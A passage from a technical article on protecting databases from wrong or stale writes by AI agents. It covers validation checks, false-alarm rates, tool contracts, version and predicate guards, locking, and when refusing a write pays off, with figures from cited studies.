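A second model can read the instruction, the record and the proposed write, and judge whether they are consistent. Unlike a formula, it might notice an expired certificate, but it may also raise too many false alarms to be useful.

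Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, tested whether language models could tell if a company's financial statements were numerically consistent. The statements came from 43 large American companies, and the main comparison used 43 clean sets and 62 sets with one altered number. Nine of the fourteen complete runs flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean statements. When a model flags nearly everything, a high detection rate is little evidence that it can tell wrong values from correct ones, because a program that rejected every write would also catch every error.

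One run flagged none of the clean statements and caught every altered one. When Panda rounded the figures, as real reports do, the same model still raised no false alarms but caught only 79% of the errors. Zero false alarms in 43 cases is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

The prompt gave the models a list of relationships to check, and Panda thinks assumptions the prompt introduced caused some of the trouble, so another prompt might give very different results. Anyone who uses a model as a checker should first test it on a few hundred correct writes to see how often it flags them by mistake, because the number of errors it finds is meaningless without that rate. They should also use ordinary software, not a model, to compare sums that software can compare exactly.

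A person can consider evidence that no rule covers, such as a phone call from the supplier. But people are slow and expensive, so Hoogland and colleagues recommend manual review only for records likely to contain errors that greatly affect the published figures. For a shop, those might be the records that hold prices of items that sell in large numbers.

Ordering the review queue could help reviewers find more errors. Manoj and colleagues divided each of a record's scores by the threshold for that check, then ranked the records by their highest result. In artificial data with 15% errors, reviewing the top tenth of the list uncovered 64% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth. They assumed that the reviewer recognises every error, but a tired employee approving a long list of prices may miss some.

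### What a strict gate let through

The same work provides the most useful test of such checks on real data. Manoj and colleagues wanted a database of how strongly applying a voltage changes the way various crystals bend light. The values were scattered over five decades of papers. In their pipeline, GPT-4o, by now an old model, read the papers, and a set of rules, the gate, decided what could enter the database.

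In the latest run, 43 papers yielded 816 proposed values. The gate accepted 414, held 215 for review and rejected 187, with a recorded reason each time. The most common reason was a damaged, missing or unfamiliar label (195 values), followed by values outside the scope of the database (137) and results that a paper had quoted from another source (86). Some of the 402 stopped values were correct but were held because they had unusual labels.

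Manoj and colleagues then compared 112 accepted values from three papers with a hand-compiled reference. Only 64 matched in every respect, and 30 were demonstrably defective. Eleven of the 30 had the right number under the wrong label, like a price stored as a stock level. Several others were wrong by a factor of 10 or 100.

A further set of simple checks that needed no reference values caught 21 of the 30 defects. Most of the gain came from a rule about which measurements are physically possible for a given crystal. The gate already had this rule but applied it to only one class of crystal. The checks flagged 29 values in all, five of which were correct. Most of the nine defects they missed were plausible numbers under allowed labels.

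These percentages probably overstate the problem for ordinary papers. The three papers were old and dense, one was a scan, and Manoj and colleagues describe the audit as a stress test. But they knew this data well when they chose the extra checks, so the same checks might do worse on other data.

To measure detection properly, they also built artificial collections of about 1,300 records each, in which they knew every error. With 15% of the records wrong, the combined checks found 81% of the errors, and 85% of the flagged values really were wrong. Detection varied greatly with the type of error:

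| Type of error | Share found | Nearest equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or scale | 100% | Euros in a field for cents |
| Wrong label or lost condition | 96–98% | A price stored as a stock level |
| Wrong value repeated in several sources | 78% | An old price copied into several lists |
| Invented value | 68% | A made-up quantity |
| Misread digit or decimal point | 57% | 1530 instead of 1350 |
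| Value from another, often similar, material | 55% | The price of A-240 in the record for A-204 |

No check did well alone. Range limits never flagged a correct value but caught only 38% of the unit errors. Comparing sources was almost as precise and found 58% of all errors, but it couldn't work for materials with only one or two reports. Manoj and colleagues acknowledge that the exact percentages depend on how they designed the artificial data. The ranking of the error types is more convincing because the same pattern appears in the real audit, where plausible errors also survived.

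Undetected extreme values are especially harmful when people pick out the largest or smallest values. With 15% errors and no cleaning, 89% of the twenty largest values in the artificial data were wrong. Low values cause the same problem in a shop, where an item mispriced at 13.5 cents will appear at the top of any list that customers sort from lowest to highest price.

This pipeline filled a new database from papers and never updated live records. It had no old values to compare against, no other workers changing the data, and plenty of time to hold a doubtful value. When a shop refuses a price change, customers keep paying the old price, which may also be wrong. Leaving a scientific entry blank for a month usually does much less harm.

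### How many correct writes a check blocks

Wrong writes are usually rare, so even a check with few false alarms can block more correct writes than wrong ones. For example, if an agent makes 10,000 writes and 1% are wrong, a check that flags 80% of the wrong writes and 2% of the correct ones will flag 80 wrong writes and 198 correct ones.

| | Wrong writes | Correct writes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 198 |
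| Allowed | 20 | 9,702 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The check reduces the number of wrong values in the database from 100 to 20, a large improvement. But 198 of the 278 blocks, or 71%, are benign. In general, the share of blocks that stop a real error is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of writes that are wrong, s is the share of wrong writes that the check detects, and f is the share of correct writes that it flags. In the illustration this is 29%. If the agent improves until only 0.1% of its writes are wrong, the check catches 8 errors and blocks about 200 correct writes, so the share falls to 4%. A better agent thus makes the same check look worse.

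Manoj and colleagues found that when the error rate in their artificial data fell from 15% to 5%, the share of flagged values that were wrong fell from 85% to 55%. They recommend adjusting the thresholds as extraction improves.

Adding checks makes false alarms more frequent. If five checks each flag 2% of correct writes independently, and any one of them can block a write, together they block 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of correct writes. In the illustration, that is about 950 correct writes blocked.

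Real false-alarm rates can be far above 2%. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o. Each rule required an earlier approval for a risky type of action, such as a payment, a deletion or sending data out. The rules caught 70.1% of successful attacks, but they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The false-alarm rate in banking tasks was 79.2%, because legitimate banking consists largely of payments. If a check blocked 29.3% of the correct writes in the illustration, the shop would have to deal with about 2,900 wrongly blocked writes.

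The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules fired on every action of a risky type, whatever had come before it. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help select runs for human review but aren't fit for blocking actions. They studied attacks and counted whole runs, so 29.3% isn't an estimate for checks on values. It does show what happens when a rule depends on information the system doesn't record. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* reports a similar measure for checks on changed records.

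Two other monitors show why a shop should compare any check with chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested one that took very little compute and withheld an agent's answer when the record of its work looked suspicious. On three open models, 30–45% of the withheld answers were wrong, but so were 43–55% of all answers, so withholding at random would have worked at least as well. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that looked for agents stuck in loops. On a retail benchmark, only 31% of its alarms were right, slightly fewer than chance would give. On coding tasks, a strict threshold removed all false alarms but caught only 11.3% of the failures. Both monitors predicted the failure of a whole task, which is harder to define than a wrong price.

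A check that raises no alarms may still be missing errors. *Mechanizing the User's Eye (2026)* reports on a monitor that ran for twelve days in a working system without raising an alarm. Its precision is undefined because there were no alarms to count as right or wrong. A team can learn more by putting deliberate errors into a copy of its database and running the check on them along with a sample of correct writes.

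Statistical offices adjust their rules for the same reason. In *A Generic Tool to Assess Impact of Changing Edit Rules*, Silva, Bucknall and colleagues describe revising the checks for a UK business survey to reduce false alarms and costs while preserving data quality.

### Conditions before and after the call

Developers can organise these checks as a contract for each tool. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, borrow the form from Hoare logic, a method for proving that programs are correct:

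{P} t {Q}

Here t is the tool, P is a *precondition* that must hold before the tool runs, and Q is a *postcondition* that its result must satisfy. ToolGate keeps a list of facts it has already verified. It runs the tool only if P holds, then tests the result against Q. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to the list; otherwise it discards the result and tries another tool.

In one example, a user asks for the weather in New York. The precondition requires only that a location exists. A weather tool returns 72 degrees and sunshine, but the postcondition also requires the humidity, so ToolGate rejects the result. A second tool returns all three, and its result passes. The rejected answer was probably good enough for the user, so this is arguably a benign block. It did little harm because another tool was available.

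In tests on a benchmark of tools connected to real services, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls. Precondition checks rejected 17.6% of calls, including 8.4% for invented values or names. Postcondition checks rejected 11.8%, more than half of them for empty results. The 29.4% total covers all calls, including bad ones, so its closeness to the 29.3% of Kekatos and colleagues is a coincidence. Liu and colleagues sort the rejections by type of error but don't report how many of the rejected calls were fine.

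The contracts seemed to help. On three groups of tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded on average 57.0% of the time with both preconditions and postconditions, 52.5% with only postconditions, 46.2% with only preconditions, and 37.6% with neither.

This suggests that testing results is worth more than testing conditions beforehand, but the lesson doesn't carry over directly to database writes, because ToolGate protects only its own list of facts. It can ignore a weather report it rejects, but by the time it rejects the result of `update_item`, the tool has already run and the wrong price may be in the shop's database.

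The software has to test a write's precondition after the model generates the arguments, and the precondition has to include those arguments. In the algorithm that Liu and colleagues print, the software tests P before the arguments exist, so the test can't cover a proposed price. For the shop, the precondition could require that the item exists, that the price is a whole number, and that d is below 0.5.

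The handler can make the postcondition effective by testing it inside a transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE items
SET unit_price_cents = 1350, version = version + 1
WHERE item_id = 'A-204';
-- The handler now tests the result.
COMMIT;   -- or ROLLBACK if a test fails
```

Before committing, the handler can check that the statement changed exactly one row, that the stored price equals the old one plus 8%, and that the stock is unchanged. These checks would catch a mistyped identifier that matches no item, and a price of 13.50 that the column has rounded to 14. If a check fails, the handler rolls back and the price stays at 1250. A rollback can't recall an email announcing the new price, so the handler should send one only after the commit.

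## Refusing a write when the record has changed

The stock value of 35 would pass every check described so far. It is a whole number close to the old one, and the subtraction behind it is correct. It is wrong only because the shop sold ten more units after the agent read the record. To catch this error, software has to run a *commit guard*, a test of the record at the moment of the write, and block the write if the test fails.

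### From Kung and Robinson to a version number

Databases had this problem long before agents. The traditional solution was to lock a record so that nobody else could change it. In 1981 H. T. Kung and John Robinson described an alternative in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*. Their method is optimistic because it assumes conflicts are rare and deals with them only when they occur.

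*CoAgent* explains that under optimistic concurrency control, a transaction runs without locks while the software lists everything the transaction reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. Before the transaction commits, the software checks whether another transaction has since overwritten anything on the list. If not, it installs all the buffered writes at once. Otherwise it discards them and restarts the transaction.

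For a single record, a version number reduces this check to one comparison:

```sql
UPDATE items
SET stock = 35, version = 18
WHERE item_id = 'A-204' AND version = 17;
```

The agent read version 17. If nobody has changed the item since, the statement matches one row and sets the stock to 35. If another worker has sold 10 units, the version is now 18, so the statement matches no row and the stock stays at 30.

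The comparison and the change happen in the same statement, so no other write can come between them. If two agents send such a statement at once, only one succeeds. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* with 7,000 pairs of simultaneous updates on SQLite, a small database engine, and exactly one update in each pair took effect.

PostgreSQL doesn't treat a statement that matches no row as an error. It reports that it changed zero rows, and the handler has to read that number:

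```python
if rows_changed != 1:
    return {"error": "No change made. Read A-204 again."}
```

If the handler ignores the count and returns "success", the agent will tell the user that it deducted the 5 units. The database still holds 30, the true stock is 25, and nobody has a reason to check. If the agent keeps notes, the false success can also persist after the session ends. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that notes "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order. In the paper's design, the database saves a receipt in the same transaction as the write, and the agent's notes change only once the receipt exists.

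A version guard also requires every other program that writes to the table to raise the version. If the shop's till lowers the stock but leaves the version at 17, the version still matches and the guard allows the write of the wrong value, 35. A trigger that raises the version on every update is safer than relying on each program to do it.

Many agents reach records through a web service and never send SQL. HTTP, the protocol of the web, has an equivalent guard. The server sends a tag with the record, and the client returns the tag in a header when it wants to make a change:

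```
If-Match: "17"
```

If the tag no longer matches, the server refuses the change with status code 412. Zheng and colleagues point to similar features in Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, and in Amazon's database DynamoDB. Developers should test that a service enforces the header, because a service that doesn't support the header may ignore it and make the change anyway.

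### Why a separate check leaves a gap

A programmer might write the guard like this instead:

```python
item = get_item("A-204")
if item["version"] == 17:
    update_item("A-204", stock=35)
```

This is not equivalent, because a sale can arrive between the second and third lines. The check then passes on version 17, and the write overwrites version 18.

The risk of checking a record separately from writing to it depends on the length of the gap between the check and the write. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into that gap every time, a separate check was exactly as unsafe as no check. When they left the timing to chance, with up to sixteen other writers each making about 20 changes a second, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. Under one of the heaviest loads, 66% of attempts without any check were unsafe.

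A separate check before the write removes most of the risk, as long as ordinary software runs both steps. If the agent checks and writes in separate tool calls, the model generates text between them, and the gap grows from milliseconds to seconds. Where the database supports it, a conditional update closes the gap completely and takes no longer to run, so there is little reason to use anything weaker.

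### Comparing the old value

If a table has no version column, the guard can compare the field itself:

```sql
UPDATE items
SET stock = 35
WHERE item_id = 'A-204' AND stock = 40;
```

Unlike a version number check, this guard allows the write if a colleague has only corrected the item's description, which would raise the version without affecting the stock.

A value guard cannot detect that a value has changed and then changed back. Often this does no harm. If the shop sells 10 units and then receives a delivery of 10, the stock is 40 again and 35 is still the right result. But suppose an agent is about to raise a price from 1250 to 1350 when a colleague makes the same increase and a manager cancels it, restoring 1250. The price matches the value the agent read, so the guard allows the write, and the agent reinstates the increase the manager cancelled. A version guard would have refused the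 write, because the two changes would have moved the version from 17 to 19.

Lyu and colleagues address this problem in their safety argument by assuming that any change that could affect a condition also changes the tag that the guard compares. A counter that only goes up meets this requirement, but a hash (a short code computed from the record's contents) doesn't fully meet it, because it returns to its old value if the contents change back.

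### Testing the facts that the write depends on

A version guard refuses a write after any change to the record. A *predicate guard* tests only the facts that the write depends on:

```sql
UPDATE items
SET stock = stock - 5, version = version + 1
WHERE item_id = 'A-204' AND stock >= 5;
```

If the stock has fallen from 40 to 30, this statement correctly stores 25. If only 3 units are left, it changes nothing. A correction to the description does not affect the result.

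Predicate guards work best with relative writes. Suppose an agent needs to deduct 5 units from a stock of 40. If it writes the absolute value 35, the guard has to require that the stock is still exactly 40, and it will refuse the write if any units have sold in the meantime. If the agent uses a relative write that subtracts 5, the guard only has to require that at least 5 units remain.

The guard must also prevent an agent from repeating a change that somebody else has already made. If it only checks that the item is still on sale, a manager and an agent could both apply the same 8% increase. The database must also record which instructions it has carried out, and the guard must check that record before allowing the write.

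A disadvantage of a predicate guard is that a developer has to list the relevant facts in advance, which a version guard doesn't require.

### Row locks and serializable transactions

Some checks are too complicated for a `WHERE` clause. The handler can then lock the row, run its checks in ordinary code, and write:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT stock, version FROM items
WHERE item_id = 'A-204' FOR UPDATE;
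-- The handler checks the values here.
UPDATE items SET stock = 35, version = version + 1
WHERE item_id = 'A-204';
COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` makes other writers wait until the transaction ends, so nothing can change the item between the check and the write.

PostgreSQL can also run transactions at the *serializable* level, which guarantees that simultaneous transactions produce the same result as if they had run one at a time, in some order. If PostgreSQL can't guarantee this, it cancels a transaction with an error, and the handler has to start that transaction again.

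Neither method protects a value that the agent read before the transaction began. Suppose the agent reads 40 and, 30 seconds later, calls a tool that opens a serializable transaction and writes 35. The database has no record that 35 was based on 40, so it finds no conflict even if the record changed in between. He and Yu stress that a commit can be valid for the database when the agent no longer has any justification for it. The handler must read the record again inside the transaction and compare the value with the one the agent read.

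### Comparing the guards

ShiftGuard, a test suite by Zheng and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of these guards for agents. The first version of their preprint, from September 2026, used only a simulator, and a revision added a real PostgreSQL database.

ShiftGuard has sixteen operations from computer systems management, such as restarting a failed job or granting a user a role. In one, an agent is allowed to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, if the snapshot has passed validation. Another program changes something between the agent's read and its write. These changes come in pairs, one harmful and one harmless. For the snapshot, the harmful change might mark the validation as failed, while the harmless one updates an audit field and leaves the snapshot fit for promotion. Both changes raise the version from 17 to 18.

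Each guard faced the same 3,520 scripted decisions. A separate program then read the database's log and judged whether each write had been safe.

| Guard | Unsafe writes, as a share of all decisions | Writes blocked after a harmless change | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
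| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

The global guard uses one counter for the whole system and refuses a write if anything has changed. In a shop, a new price for one item would block stock updates for every other item.

Most of these percentages follow from the test's design. Of the 3,520 decisions, 1,600 (45.5%) had a harmful change, and without a guard every one of them ended in an unsafe write. Another 1,600 had a harmless change. In 1,280 of those (80%), the change raised the record's version, and the version guard refused the write every time. In the other 320, the change was in a different table. The test therefore confirms that the guards behave as expected on a real database, but it doesn't show how often a business would see an unsafe write or a benign block.

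The trials with random timing better indicate the range of needless refusals. With sixteen other writers, the version guard needlessly blocked between 5% and 46% of all attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless. Under the load with the most harmless changes, agents safely completed 78% of attempts with the predicate guard, 34% with the version guard and 4% with the global guard. A version guard blocks few writes needlessly where most changes to a record matter, but many where colleagues constantly edit unimportant fields.

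In the scripted trials, the row lock had the highest rate of safe completions, 89.8% compared with 74.4% for the predicate guard. The lock made the other program wait, so many harmful changes took effect only after the agent's write. For example, if a manager withdraws an approval just after the agent has acted on it, the write was still justified when it happened.

ShiftGuard probably makes predicate guards look better than they would in a shop, because all sixteen operations store a fixed result, such as the status "running" or four workers. None stores a number that the agent calculated from the old value, such as a stock of 35. A predicate guard for that kind of write has to test the old value, so it would refuse about as often as the stock changes.

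Another limit is that Zheng and colleagues developed the judging program for the same tasks as the guards, so both could be wrong in the same way about what is safe. The tests were also limited to a database on a single machine, with scripts as the other writers.

### When the model makes up the version number

A version guard requires the version of the record that the agent read. The model can supply it through a tool argument such as `expected_version`, or the handler can save the version when it returns the record to the agent.

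If the model supplies the version number, it can hallucinate that number like any other value. Suppose the agent reads version 17 but writes 18 in its tool call. If another worker's sale then raises the version to 18, the two numbers match and the guard lets the outdated stock of 35 through.

Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models and ran them all through both kinds of version guard. When the guard relied on the version number supplied by the model, 4.9% of decisions ended in unsafe writes, compared with none when it used the software's own record.

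The results behind this average differ greatly between models. The table also includes a fourth small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and two larger ones, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately. They collected proposals from the small models again on different hardware.

| Model | Unsafe writes, first collection | Unsafe writes, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma4-8B | 0% | 1.0% |
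| Phi-4-mini | 14.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.8% | 31.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | not tested | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | not tested | 1.1% |

Phi-4-mini alone accounts for the 4.9%, because the other two models in that average had no unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version from the one it had seen, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 36.5%. When given the same task and random seed on the new hardware, Llama-3.2-3B chose the same action every time but gave the same version in only 57% of cases.

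The wrong version numbers also caused needless refusals. If the record is still at version 17 and the model gives 18, the guard blocks a correct write. Agents safely completed 37.8% of the decisions when the model supplied the version number, compared with 41.7% when the software kept it.

These are small models, and Zheng and colleagues ran them in compressed form with reasoning switched off. A leading commercial model would probably copy a two-digit number correctly almost every time. But even Qwen3.5-27B caused unsafe writes in about one in ninety decisions, and the remedy takes little work. The developer removes the version from the tool's arguments, and the handler stores it with the agent's session.

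The handler still has to store the right version. Suppose the agent reads 40 at version 17 and works out 35. It then rereads the item for another reason, when the stock is 30 and the version is 18, but still writes 35. If the handler uses the version from the latest read, the guard passes and the stock is wrong. Lyu and colleagues require the version to come from the same observation as the value the software checked. With an absolute write, the handler can't easily tell which of the two reads the model used. A relative write avoids the problem because the database does the subtraction.

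### Conditions that the guard doesn't cover

A predicate guard tests only the conditions written into it. Zheng and colleagues removed conditions from their guards one at a time. Without the permission condition, the guard let through every write attempted after permission was withdrawn. The same happened when the guard read the permission from an outdated cache. A guard that tested the right conditions on the wrong record let through 36% of the harmful changes.

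They also tried five harmful changes that no condition in the complete guard covered:

- An approval expires before the agent grants a role.
- Somebody promotes a newer snapshot first.
- Another replacement of the same password or key is already under way.
- A new job starts to use a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The remaining quota runs out before the agent adds workers.

The predicate guard let all five through in every trial. The version guard stopped the first three, because those changes altered the record itself, but missed the new job and the exhausted quota, which were in other tables. The main argument for a version guard, despite its needless refusals, is that it can catch a problem no one foresaw.

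Zheng and colleagues then tried to repair the guard for the file. Deleting the file meant marking its record as deleted, which is safe only if no row in a second table refers to it. They tested three guards, with 100 trials for each guard and situation:

| Guard | Unsafe deletions when the new reference was already committed | Unsafe deletions when the new reference arrived at the same time |
|---|---|---|
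| Conditions on the file's own record | 100% | 100% |
| Same, plus a search for references in the same statement | 0% | 100% |
| Lock on the file's record, then a search for references | 0% | 0% |

The search in the middle row can miss a reference that another transaction is adding. At PostgreSQL's default isolation level, a statement sees the data that other transactions had committed when it began. The deletion began before the other transaction committed the new reference, then waited for that transaction to finish. When the deletion resumed, its search still used the second table as it was when the deletion began.

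The guard that worked requires both programs to lock the file's record first. The deletion waits for the lock and then searches in a *new* statement, which finds the reference. This raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The guard works only if every program that adds references also takes the lock, so the developer may have to change software unrelated to the agent.

The same problem can occur with a shared budget. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each try to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both check the budget before either transfer is recorded, so both transfers go ahead and the team has spent 11. A version guard on the accounts wouldn't prevent this, because each agent changes a different account.

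One remedy is to store the total in a record of its own and update it in the same transaction as the transfer:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET spent = spent + 1
WHERE team = 'sales' AND spent + 1 <= daily_limit;
```

Both agents now have to change the same row. The second waits for the first, finds that the team has already spent 10, and changes nothing. The handler then cancels the transfer.

Peng and Wu accept that a developer can write such a transaction by hand, but object that doing so puts the spending rule in the tool's code, where the people responsible for the rule can't easily review or change it. Their system, MasuGate, keeps the rules in separate files, has each tool declare which shared totals it affects, and protects those totals until the write commits. For a shop with one budget rule, the SQL above is simpler.

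Waiting for a person's approval makes the gap longer. If a manager approves a transfer when the team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, another transfer may use the last credit before the first one runs. Peng and Wu give two solutions. The software can check the budget again after the approval, but then the manager may have approved a transfer that can no longer run. Or it can reserve the credit when it asks the manager, and release it if she declines. Reserving the credit ensures that it is still available if she approves, but other people can't use it while she decides.

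Some facts that a write depends on aren't in the database. He and Yu describe an agent that orders from a supplier because the supplier has a valid certificate. While the agent is working, the issuer withdraws the certificate. The shop's copy of the file hasn't changed, so a comparison of the file would pass. Calling the issuer just before the write would help, but as with any separate check, the fact could still change between the check and the write. When Zheng and colleagues checked permissions in a separate service before writing, 9.1% of scripted decisions were unsafe because the permission disappeared just after the check. With random timing, at most 0.5% were unsafe.

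He and Yu propose closing this gap by having the outside service guarantee its answer until the write is permanent. Their prototype stopped every fault they deliberately introduced and added 3.22 milliseconds to the average commit. Persuading an outside certificate issuer to offer this guarantee is probably harder than building the prototype.

### Rechecking only what a change affects

A version guard could be much less wasteful if software checked what had changed before refusing a write. Lyu and colleagues built a system called ATR that does this. It stores the facts behind a pending action and the conditions that must stay true, then rechecks the relevant conditions when a fact changes.

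Their main example is a customer who wants a refund of £80. The agent finds that the order arrived, that the item was defective, that nobody has refunded it yet, and that the agent may refund up to £100. It proposes the refund and waits for approval. Five different things might happen in the meantime:

| Change | Effect on the £80 refund | ATR's response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None | Updates the name and continues |
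| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | Still within the limit | Continues |
| A colleague corrects the record: the item had no defect | No longer justified | Asks the agent to plan again |
| The limit falls from £100 to £50 | Over the limit | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Would pay the customer twice | Blocks the refund |

A guard that compared the versions of all these records would stop the refund in all five cases, although the first two changes are harmless.

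Lyu and colleagues ran ATR 210,000 times on refunds, purchasing and computer system repair, and it gave the intended response every time. A version guard also stopped every unjustified action, but it made the agent plan again after all 84,000 harmless changes. The 210,000 runs repeated only 15 cases and used no language model, and the same business rules determined both ATR's conditions and the expected answers. The results show that the program works as its designers intended, but they show little about how it would handle real refunds.

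Like ATR, a simpler program that rechecked every condition after every change made no mistakes. ATR was faster, taking about 0.01 milliseconds compared with 2.6 when the agent had recorded 4,093 reads, but the difference hardly matters when the model itself takes many seconds. It could matter more if each condition required a request to another service, which these timings don't include. A small business would do well to start by rechecking every condition.

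Rechecking everything the agent read also avoids ATR's most dangerous failure, which is allowing an unsafe action because its link to a crucial fact is missing. When Lyu and colleagues randomly removed 1%, 5% and 10% of the links between a crucial fact and the refund that depended on it, ATR wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions, so nearly every missing link let one through. Rechecking everything requires more checks, and neither approach helps if nobody wrote down the condition.

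ATR's check is also separate from the write, so the write still needs a commit guard. In one test, the refund limit fell after ATR's check but before the write. A guard that compared only the order's version allowed the refund in all 100 repetitions, because the order hadn't changed. When the guard also compared the limit's version, it refused all 100. To stop the insurance claims that agents approved under an outdated policy limit, a guard would likewise have to compare both the claim's version and the limit's.

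### Why long tasks strain locks and retries

Guards, locks and retries are cheap when a transaction takes milliseconds. An agent that takes minutes changes the calculation.

Consider retries first. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance that nobody changes a record during an attempt of length t is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of changes. If the agent starts again after every refusal, the average number of attempts is the inverse of that chance:

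N = e^(λt)

For an item that changes six times an hour, the results are:

| Time for one attempt | Average number of attempts | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.05 | 32 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 2.7 | 27 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 10 hours |

A predicate guard helps because λ then counts only the changes that matter. If only one change in ten matters, the 30-minute task needs 1.35 attempts on average and takes about 40 minutes.

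If the agent instead locks the item for 30 minutes, it will finish at the first attempt, but on average three other updates will have to wait. If one of those is a sale at the till, the customer could wait up to half an hour.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATCC*, tested a flight-booking agent running on GPT-4, now an old model, and kept a database transaction open for the whole task. The agent's transactions averaged about 20 seconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for ordinary ones. A failed attempt could waste up to 100,300 tokens. Two runs with the same goal also shared less than half of their plan, so a retry doesn't simply repeat the first attempt.

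Their system, ATCC, switches between the two methods. The agent starts without locks while it searches for flights. As it gets closer to booking, ATCC begins to lock the records that many other transactions need, and gives priority to transactions that would take a lot of work to repeat. Compared with retries alone, ATCC completed 2.5 times as many agent transactions and cut the average tokens per transaction from about 33,000 to 13,000. Compared with locks alone, it completed twice as many agent transactions, and the database's total throughput, including ordinary transactions, was nearly ten times higher.

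Zhou and colleagues also report improvements of up to ten-thousandfold, but those come from standard database benchmarks that used random pauses of 1 to 20 milliseconds between operations in place of a model. A model takes much longer than that to respond, so the twofold improvement with a real agent is more believable.

*CoAgent* found similar overhead when two agents worked on shared data. The researchers built ten pairs of tasks that were certain to conflict, so the results describe heavy contention rather than typical use. With locks, the agents reached a *deadlock*, where each waits for a record that the other holds, 0.81 times per trial. They finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one after the other. With retries, the agents had 0.95 failed attempts per trial, and they were slower and used 83% more tokens than if they had worked one after the other.

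*CoAgent* proposes to tell the affected agent about a change and let it repair its own work. In one pair of tasks, an agent was replacing a faulty version of some software. A second agent was setting up a copy of one of the affected services, and read the faulty version before the first had replaced it. The researchers ran this pair under each method:

| Method | Time | Did the copy end up with the right version? |
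|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Retries | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Notification and repair | 32.8 s | Yes |

The second agent discarded about 32 seconds of work with retries, but with a notification it identified the version as the only wrong value and corrected it.

This approach is attractive for tasks that take a lot of work to repeat, but it provides a weaker guarantee than a commit guard. In 5 of 100 trials, the agent received the notification and misjudged whether it mattered. The model was inexpensive, and a stronger one might do better. Writes also take effect immediately, and the software or the agent corrects any wrong ones afterwards. In the example, the repair came 6.4 seconds after the change that made it necessary. A shop that worked this way could sell items at a wrong price until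 the agent fixed it.

None of this machinery is necessary for a single price or stock level. The agent can read and think without holding a lock or transaction open, and the handler can then make one guarded write that takes a few milliseconds. Zhou and colleagues' figures support separating the reading from the writing. In the last phase of a booking, the agent touched only 3% of the rows it used in the whole task, but made more than 90% of its writes.

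## When to refuse, and what happens after a refusal

A handler that fails closed makes no change if a check fails, and also if it can't get a result because the check doesn't finish in time, there is no baseline to compare with, or the unit can't be established. Suppose the agent proposes a price of 13.50 for item A-204 and names no currency. The handler keeps the current price of 1250 cents until somebody states the unit, rather than guessing euros and converting.

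The rule belongs in the handler because models differ widely in what they do when they lack the facts, and a team that relies on one model's caution could lose that protection by switching to another. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tested agents that lacked evidence they needed before acting. GLM-4.7-Flash acted before restoring the evidence in 74.7% of cases, Qwen3-14B in 72.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in only 0.8%.

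### When refusing pays

Let p be the chance that a proposed write is wrong, L_w the loss from storing a wrong value, and L_b the cost of a benign block, such as an employee's time to inspect a correct price and release it. If the handler allows the write, the expected loss is pL_w. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − p)L_b, because the block is benign only when the write was correct. Refusing is cheaper when

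(1 − p)L_b < pL_w

which rearranges to

p > L_b / (L_w + L_b)

If a wrong price costs the shop €200 and a benign block costs €2, the threshold is 2/202, or about 1%.

With such a low threshold, a check can be worth having even if most of the writes it blocks are correct. In the earlier illustration, a check on 10,000 writes blocked 80 wrong ones and 198 correct ones. At these costs, it saves €16,000 and wastes €396. When the agent improved until only 0.1% of its writes were wrong, just 4% of the blocks stopped a real error, but the check still saved €1,600 at a cost of about €400. The check costs more than it saves only when fewer than about one write in 4,000 is wrong.

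The formula assigns no loss to refusing a wrong write, although someone still has to find the right value. If every refusal carries a loss of L_b, the threshold becomes L_b/L_w, which is exactly 1% here. This change matters only when L_b and L_w are close.

The threshold also depends on the field. If a wrong product description costs €5 to correct, the threshold is 2/7, or 29%, and the same check would barely break even. For a drug dose, L_w is so large that almost any doubt justifies a refusal.

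When a check can't run, p is the agent's usual error rate only if the check's failure is unrelated to the agent's errors. If it is unrelated and the usual rate is 1%, refusing and allowing cost the shop about the same, so it may be reasonable to let writes through until the check works again. But if a price feed goes down, the agent and the check may both lose the data they need, and p is then much higher than usual.

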